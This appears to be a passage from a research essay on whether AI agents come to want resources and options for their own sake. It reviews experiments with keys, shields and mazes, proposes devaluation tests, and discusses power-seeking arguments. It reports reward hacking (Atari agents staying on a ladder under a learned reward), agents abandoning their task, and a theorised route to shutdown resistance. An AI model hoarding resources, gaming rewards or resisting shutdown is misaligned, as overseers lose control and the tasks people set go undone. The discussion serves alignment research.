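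They tried two adversaries. Prioritized level replay (PLR) stores high-regret mazes and reuses them. ACCEL also makes small changes to the stored mazes, here without changing the number of keys or chests. Both adversaries need an estimate of regret, and its quality made a big difference in this game. When the researchers computed the best possible return exactly, by comparing 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests, ACCEL was robust at every positive proportion of spare-key mazes they tested.

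Without that knowledge, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. The practical estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved in a maze as the best possible return. If an agent occupied with collecting keys has never opened more than one of the three chests, the estimator treats one chest as the maximum and gives a regret of zero. The adversary then does not select the mazes that would have corrected the agent.

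So agents can learn to leave spare keys alone, but the experiment cannot show what they do with keys once no chests are left to open. Each episode ends as soon as the agent has opened as many chests as its keys and the maze allow.

### Shields without monsters

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduces a similar game, Monster Gridworld, that does continue after the resource becomes useless. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Shields never earn a reward themselves, and they are useless once all five monsters are gone.

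Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then tested them on 200-step episodes. These agents often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step or 200-step episodes had experienced grids without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, these agents picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random.

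This is better evidence of overvaluation than the spare keys. The agents could see the whole grid, so they could see that there were no monsters, and collecting shields meant getting fewer apples. The training was not too short either, since every agent had at least 3 billion steps. The results also fit the K-task model well. Agents that had never met a useless shield overrated shields, while agents that had met some became indifferent to them. An indifferent agent still picks up a few shields by accident, which is why the comparison with random movement matters.

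The preference was partial even in the agents trained on short episodes. Shah and colleagues place it in the middle of a range between always preferring shields to apples and preferring them only when monsters are around. They did not test whether the agents wanted shields or had a habit of walking to them.

### A language model and a key with no door

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, the language model whose internal maps they studied, on a task in which it had to reach a goal. In the basic version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. They then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use.

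The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Only 2.8 percent of its moves were non-optimal, however. The 75 percent is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because a move off the shortest route to the goal will often bring the model closer to a key lying off that route, whether or not the key attracts it. The natural control would be to remove the key and count non-optimal moves toward the square where it had been.

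In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. A model that always followed one of the two paths and had no preference between them should pick it up about 50 percent of the time, and with about 100 runs, chance would rarely produce so large a difference. However, the model might have favoured that path for other reasons. Arghal and colleagues also ran matched grids without the key, but they report how much the routes with and without the key overlapped rather than how often the model took the same path when it was empty. The model reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs with the key and 75.5 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

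Taking a key that lies on a shortest path requires no detour, so this version cannot show that the model went after the key for its own sake. The first version provides better evidence on this question because the model sometimes left the shortest route.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that this behaviour comes from the text language models are trained on. In many stories and game guides, finding a key means making progress, and this association may compete with the goal in the prompt. If so, the model favours keys because it picked up the association from people, for whom keys usually are useful, rather than because fetching keys had earned it reward. Training on text alone could therefore produce the same behaviour by a separate route.

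The prompt offers a more ordinary explanation. It included an instruction to use as few steps as possible, but also a description of how keys and doors work, with emphasis on the need to pick up the key before opening a door. These instructions were there even when there was no door. The model also ran at a low reasoning setting, so it may have followed the advice about keys without checking whether it applied. Reward training could also explain the behavior, since developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement as well as on text.

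### Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation is a standard method psychologists use to test whether an animal does something for the sake of its result. They train the animal to earn a reward, make that reward worthless to it, and see whether the animal keeps working for it.

*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which rats learned to press a lever for food. Adams then gave them the food together with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until they developed an aversion to the food. When the rats returned to the lever, those with only moderate training pressed it less. The lever no longer delivered food, so they could not have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined their existing knowledge that the lever produced this food and that the food was now bad. Psychologists call this kind of action goal-directed.

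A habit is a response to a cue, such as the sight of a lever, and does not depend on what the response will bring, so an animal acting from habit keeps pressing the lever even when it no longer wants the reward. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a long series of studies has found that animals respond to devaluation of the reward after moderate training but not after much longer training. Repetition does not reliably have this effect in people, however. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments in which extensive practice failed to produce habits.

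Researchers can also devalue food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed a lever less after 45 minutes of access to the flavour it delivered than after 45 minutes with a different flavour. Devaluation works in mazes too. *Place vs. Response Learning* explains that if a rat keeps running to food that has made it ill, researchers classify the running as a habit.

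In the chest game, the equivalent is to make the chests worthless. An agent that fetches keys only to open chests should then stop fetching them. An agent that fetches keys out of habit will continue, but so will one that values keys for their own sake. A researcher can tell these two apart by blocking the usual route to the keys, since only the agent that values them should look for another route.

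In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe how to run a devaluation experiment on an AI agent. They would train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length, then devalue the outcome and test both without feedback. They would also check whether each copy still knows which action earns which outcome. If only the copy with long training keeps working for the worthless outcome, and it still knows what its actions earn, the result points to habit. If both copies keep working and neither knows what its actions earn, the problem is weak knowledge.

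The researcher could devalue the outcome silently, by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, or tell the agent about the change. A network with fixed weights and no memory can't respond to a silent change, so it would need either further training, which might alter its other preferences, or a signal in its input during the test.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that an incomplete devaluation can mislead. A subject that still wants the outcome a little has a reason to keep working for it, and researchers may mistake this goal-directed action for a habit. An agent that is not sure a chest is empty has a similar reason to fetch the key.

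Passing the test does not prove that an agent plans, either. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an agent could also respond to devaluation by using a successor representation. This is a stored record, M(s, s′), of how often the agent expects to visit each later situation s′ after s, with later visits discounted. The agent gets its value estimate by combining this record with the reward R in each situation:

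V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

When a chest becomes worthless, R changes, and the value of holding a key falls at once without any planning. If the chest keeps its reward but its lock jams, R stays the same and M still predicts that the key will lead to an open chest. The agent will keep fetching keys until it updates M. An observer might conclude that the agent values keys for their own sake, although it is only relying on an outdated prediction. Any test should therefore include both empty chests and jammed locks.

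### A test for options that can never be exercised

The experiments with spare keys and leftover shields test whether agents go after useless resources. Nobody seems to have run the corresponding test for useless options, such as a junction whose exits will stay shut, but earlier experiments suggest how such a test could work.

An agent has to reach a reward of 1 on the far side of a maze. It can take either of two equally long routes, one through a hall with three side doors and the other through a hall with three decorative panels. During training, the reward is sometimes behind one of the side doors, so it helps to be near them. The panels never do anything. In case the doors are simply easier to notice, the researcher swaps the two designs for half of the agents, so that their doors look like panels and their panels look like doors.

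A green floor means that the doors open, and a grey floor means that they stay locked until the episode ends. The doors look the same in both cases. In the test episodes the reward is always visible at the far side, and when the floor is grey, the hall with doors has no advantage over the other hall.

The agent has to learn what grey means without being trained on the test itself. If it has never seen a grey floor, ignoring one shows only that it doesn't know what the colour means. But training in halls with locked doors may already have removed the preference, as it seems to have done with the shields. One way to avoid both problems is to teach the colours on single gates elsewhere in the maze. A second group of agents could then also train in some locked halls, to measure how much that experience helps.

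Before the main test, the researcher checks that each agent understands the signal by placing equal rewards behind a green gate and a grey one. The human version of the devaluation test in *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* has a similar check, in which participants must correctly answer six questions in a row about which action earns which outcome before they can continue. The researcher could likewise require each agent to make six correct gate choices in a row.

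Going through the hall with doors must also reduce the agent's reward, or an indifferent agent might choose it half the time. A patch of mud with a penalty of 0.05 would be enough, as long as the agent has met mud elsewhere and learned to avoid it. Raising the penalty gradually would show how much reward the agent will give up. The K-task model gives an overestimate of 0.47 for an agent that never trained on useless resources. With γ at 0.9, an agent that overrates a locked hall one step away by that much would accept a penalty of up to 0.42 to enter it.

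In a final condition, the researcher blocks the path to the hall with doors and provides a lift. The agent has used lifts to reach other rooms, but never the hall. The mud is now in front of the lift.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of answers to the question of whether the agent will cross the mud:

| What drives the agent | To reach working doors | To reach locked doors | To reach panels | To reach locked doors by lift |
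|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wants options as a means to reward | Yes, if they may be needed | No | No | No |
| It values having options for its own sake | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| It has a habit of approaching doors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| It approaches anything noticeable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| It does not understand the grey floor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

(For the working doors, the researcher would hide the reward until the agent is inside, so that the doors might be needed. For the panels, the mud moves to the other route.)

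The second and last rows are identical, so only the gates can distinguish an agent that values options for their own sake from one that misreads the signal. An agent with an outdated successor representation could produce the same pattern. A researcher could test for this by adding a condition in which the doors open but the rooms behind them are visibly empty. An agent that cares only about rewards but has an outdated representation should lose interest in that hall, while one that values options for their own sake should still give up reward to enter it.

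If the argument about learned value is right, agents that never trained in locked halls should behave as the second row describes. A stronger version, in which repeated usefulness turns a means into a lasting end, implies the same for agents that did train there, but the shield experiment makes this look doubtful. If the agents' behaviour instead follows the habit row, they could still be a nuisance in familiar surroundings, but they would be less likely to find new ways to keep their options open.

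The researcher would need to train many agents separately, because a thousand episodes from one agent show only what that agent learned. Scripted agents would be useful benchmarks, with one always taking the most efficient route to the reward and another always heading for doors.

A language model has already read about doors and keys, so the experiment would need to give them invented names. The prompt should not recommend collecting anything. The researcher could ask the model which doors can open, using a separate conversation so that the question does not influence its choice.

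Schulz and Scheuber propose two further controls for psychiatric experiments on language models, and both would be useful here. In the first, at least two models from other developers read the same prompt and predict what the subject will do. If they predict that it will give something up to reach locked doors, that behavior could be a continuation of familiar text. The second control is for cases where reward training is supposed to have produced the preference. It uses a "told copy", the model as it was before that training, with a description of the training in its prompt. The told copy must first show on another task that it can use such a description. If it then ignores the locked doors while the trained model gives something up to reach them, reading about the training was not enough to produce the preference, and the training itself becomes the more likely cause.

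## Does it matter whether resources are wanted as means or as ends?

Testing whether an agent wants options for their own sake takes an elaborate maze and many separately trained agents. The effort is worthwhile only if the answer affects what agents do, and the pseudonymous writer gwern doubts that it does.

### Prudence or a drive?

In a comment on Turner's argument for intrinsic power-seeking, gwern saw no difference between the drive Turner describes and ordinary instrumental convergence. An agent that does all sorts of jobs for billions of people can't foresee what it will need, so it makes sense for it to keep savings and buy a little extra computing capacity without a specific use in mind, much as people buy insurance. Turner predicts that agents will be easy to steer toward power and will seek it without a larger plan. Both predictions seemed to gwern to fit any flexible agent and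 to have come true already.

Gwern also argued that every agent has some level at which it acts without considering whether to. A muscle, for example, contracts when the signal arrives, whatever the movement is for. If a network contains circuits that simply push toward power, they may just be how an instrumental drive works at that level, in which case calling the push "intrinsic" adds nothing.

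Another commenter relayed Turner's reply in paraphrase. Turner meant that the whole agent desires power, while the circuits are pieces of an algorithm and don't want anything. The agent seeks power "just 'cuz", not as a step in some broader plan. Gwern wrote that he did not understand this, and the exchange ended there.

The muscle comparison is incomplete because a person's muscles stop when the person gives up on the task, whereas Turner worries about a push toward power that continues after it has stopped serving any purpose. The exchange did not settle whether training produces agents with this push, or how an observer would tell one from a prudent agent.

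Suppose an agent reserves computing capacity for jobs that need from one to ten units, all equally likely. Each unit costs 1 to reserve, and each missing unit costs 4. Another unit is worth reserving as long as the chance of needing it is above one quarter, so a prudent agent reserves eight. The average job needs 5.5 units, and the agent has capacity left over in 70 percent of jobs. The agent is only being prudent in the way gwern describes, but its behavior looks exactly like Turner's mild example of power-seeking.

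A second agent is equally prudent but also values each unused unit at 0.3 for its own sake. It reserves nine. If both agents learn that the next job needs exactly five units, both reserve five, because a spare unit is worth only 0.3 to the second agent and costs 1. If the price then falls to 0.2, the prudent agent still reserves five, while the other buys every unit available. So gwern is right that the distinction hardly matters at ordinary prices, but it matters a great deal when resources are cheap, at least if the agent values each further unit as much as the last.

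### When a means earns reward

A small mistake about means and ends can also do damage out of all proportion to its size. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this in a world with three states:

| State | Reward on each step there | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, which works with probability ε |
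| Instrumental goal | −1 | Stay, or move on to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M | Return to the common state |

The agent should maximise its average reward per step, which it does by always moving on. If M is 20 and ε is 1/15, the agent spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two, for an average reward of 19/17, or about 1.12. In the long run, starting at the instrumental goal is worth 16.8 more than starting in the common state, and starting at the terminal goal is worth 18.9 more.

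Now suppose that the designer's reward function r̂ mixes some of this value V into the true reward r:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Marklund and colleagues call β the degree of conflation. Their formulas give these results for M = 20 and ε = 1/15:

| β | Average of r̂ from always moving on | Average of r̂ from staying at the instrumental goal | True average reward of the agent that maximises r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
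| 0 | 1.12 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.13 | 1.24 | 1.31 | −1 |

The agent switches at a β of about 0.126. Above that, it stays at the instrumental goal permanently and loses 1 on every step, which is the worst possible result in this world and worse than doing nothing in the common state. With M at 1,000 and ε at 1/1,000, mixing in 0.2 percent is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has the same effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

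Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* helps explain why. Instrumental value depends on what comes later, so adding it up across events can count the same good several times. Nearly all of the 16.8 comes from the reward of 20 that is waiting one step further on. An agent that stays where it is collects a share of that reward on every step and never goes to get it. (Potential-based shaping avoids this by paying only for changes in value.)

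Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in environments that meet two conditions:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Their theorem covers only the three-state world, and they concede that a mistaken reward function in a real system is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

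Such mistakes can easily arise when designers learn a reward function from people's choices. Designers usually ask people to compare short clips of behaviour, and assume that people judge only the reward within each clip. But people also care about where a clip is leading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a blend of reward and value.

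Their best real example comes from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can do it only once, but it can be at the top of the ladder repeatedly. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, an agent walked back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. These two games were picked because they fit, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

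Marklund and colleagues also describe an odd way an agent could come to resist shutdown. If a person wants the agent to shut down, steps toward shutdown have instrumental value. An agent rewarded for the steps themselves has a reason to stay on and keep taking them. It resists shutdown without valuing survival or having any other project to protect.

### From rewards to learned wants

In the three-state world, the agent perfectly maximises a wrong reward function. The argument about learned value instead concerns agents trained on the right reward. For the result to carry over, a learned want would have to work like a reward, counting again on every step that the agent holds the resource and affecting the agent's choices. It would also have to persist through further learning.

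An accurate value estimate avoids this problem, even though the same numbers would ruin the agent's behavior if they were used as rewards. At the instrumental goal, an agent that always moves to the available state it values most compares 16.8 for staying with 18.9 for moving on, so it moves on. It would stay only if it overrated the instrumental goal by more than 2.1. Even then, it would lose 1 on every step when it was used to gaining 1.12, so if it were still learning, it would start to lower its estimate.

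The result fits better if training has given the agent its own goal, such as having as much money as possible for as long as possible, and the agent plans to achieve it. Resources fit the two conditions uncomfortably well, because an agent can usually keep money for as long as it likes but benefits only once from spending it.

Limiting a want may not stop it from displacing an agent's task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a reward for relieving a need, with a provable cap on how much they could gain that way. In both tasks tested, agents trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal at every setting checked. A need that agents could satisfy by themselves was worse than no such reward, but a modest penalty for resetting the need led them to solve the task again. This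 shows that training can produce a policy that abandons the task even when the want is too small to justify doing so. Because the designers built the reward in, the experiment does not show that a learned want would have the same effect.

### Do means leave more room for other goals?

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell think the distinction matters because it affects how an agent treats everything else. They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But fetching cocoa powder is only a means to the cake, so melting the oven or breaking the eggs in the process would defeat the purpose of the trip. A goal pursued as a means therefore comes with an unstated condition that the agent shouldn't make its other subgoals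 much harder.

The limit covers more in a restaurant, where the final goal is the restaurant's long-term success. A chef baking a cake there does not know what tomorrow's customers will order, so wasting ingredients or ruining tools would be foolish. Other chefs need to know where the eggs are. Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost every dish. A chef who cared only about the one cake might seize them all, but one baking it for the restaurant would leave them free and perhaps wipe down a counter for someone else.

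Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI with only instrumental goals and no final goal. They hope it would avoid interfering with other people's plans and act predictably. By the same reasoning, an agent that came to want resources as ends would lose these restraints. For example, a chef who valued clean plates for their own sake would have a reason to keep food off them.

Max Harms objected that the chefs cooperate because they work for the same restaurant, and that means and ends have little to do with it. He predicted that an agent with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and asked why it wouldn't learn to guard them from people. Wentworth replied that the agent would build such things only where doing so did not interfere with other subgoals, and would make them easy for others to use. Harms came to find the idea interesting, but still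 expected fixed limits to be either easy to get around or strict enough to paralyse the agent.

Other commenters pointed out that good plans sometimes break the limits. For example, a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation temporarily stops everyone from cooking. A chef's consideration for the other cooks also does little to protect the cockroaches in the kitchen. And an agent with adversaries has to protect its resources against them, which is not friendly behavior.

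Harms's objection looks strong. The agents that worry Omohundro and Bostrom want resources purely as means, and they are dangerous because their ends differ from ours. An agent that wants resources only as a means has no reason to sacrifice the goals they serve to get more of them. Whether it would sacrifice other people's goals depends on how far those overlap with its own, so an agent that gathers money only as a means could be either safer or more dangerous than one that simply likes money.

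### Is there a clean line?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks the distinction between means and ends is confused. He compares it to sorting genes into those that help an organism reproduce and those that organisms pass on for their own sake. Plants hardly ever lose the genes for chlorophyll, so one could put these genes in the second group and correctly predict that other genes will evolve to help pass them on. But chlorophyll genes are not what evolution is "for". They came early, and so much now depends on them that evolution can't easily replace them. Ngo believes human values develop in a similar way. People find strategies for satisfying their early wants, and these strategies become entrenched and lead to further strategies. He would rather describe a mind by which of its goals have power over others and which are easiest to replace.

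Some replies defended the traditional distinction between means and ends. People often hold jobs for years without growing to love them, and they come to love other things after trying them once for no particular purpose. Instrumental wants also depend on beliefs in a way that final ones do not. Someone who eats spinach only because it is healthy would stop if they learned it wasn't, but liking chocolate doesn't require such a belief.

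The spinach example can fit Ngo's description if the difference between means and ends is one of degree rather than kind, measured by how easily an agent drops a goal that no longer helps. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests how training could make such a goal harder to drop. It compares AIs that want to do well in training for its own sake with AIs that want to do well only to serve some long-term goal. The second kind need an extra check, roughly "do this only while it serves my goal", which might atrophy if training never uses it. An agent that collects keys as a means needs a similar check, and training in mazes without spare keys never uses it.

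### What an observer could look for

However one describes the motives, they lead to different behaviour in three situations:

| Situation | Wants the resource as a means | Wants it as an end |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows how much it needs, and more is cheap | Stops when it has enough | Keeps acquiring |
| One use is left, with plenty of time afterwards | Spends the resource | May keep it |
| The agent learns that the resource is useless | Gives it up for any small gain | Gives it up only if the gain is large enough |

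An agent that stops acquiring a resource could still want a certain amount of it as an end, so stopping is the least conclusive sign that the agent wants the resource only as a means. The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, for example, had a limited want and still neglected their task.

Whether an agent spends a resource can reveal even a very weak attachment to it, if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose an agent in the chest game values holding a key at h on every step and has a discount factor of γ. Keeping the key forever is worth h/(1 − γ), while using it on the last chest is worth 1. The agent therefore leaves the chest closed if h is more than 1 − γ, which is 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and only 0.01 when γ is 0.99. On the final step of an episode, though, even an agent with an h of 0.5 would open the chest, because there are no later steps on which to hold the key.

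As for giving things up, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it is gone. A researcher could run a similar test on the language model of Arghal and colleagues, which sometimes picked up a useless key, by stating in the prompt that the key opens nothing. If the model still took detours to the key, it would be much less likely that it did so because it didn't know the key was useless.

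A language model trained to obey might also hand over something it wants, and one that suspects a trick might keep something useless. The researcher should therefore tell the model that the key is useless but not ask for it back, check that the model believes this, and then offer a small reward in exchange for the key. Gradually raising the offer would measure how much the model wants the key, which is also what matters on Ngo's view.
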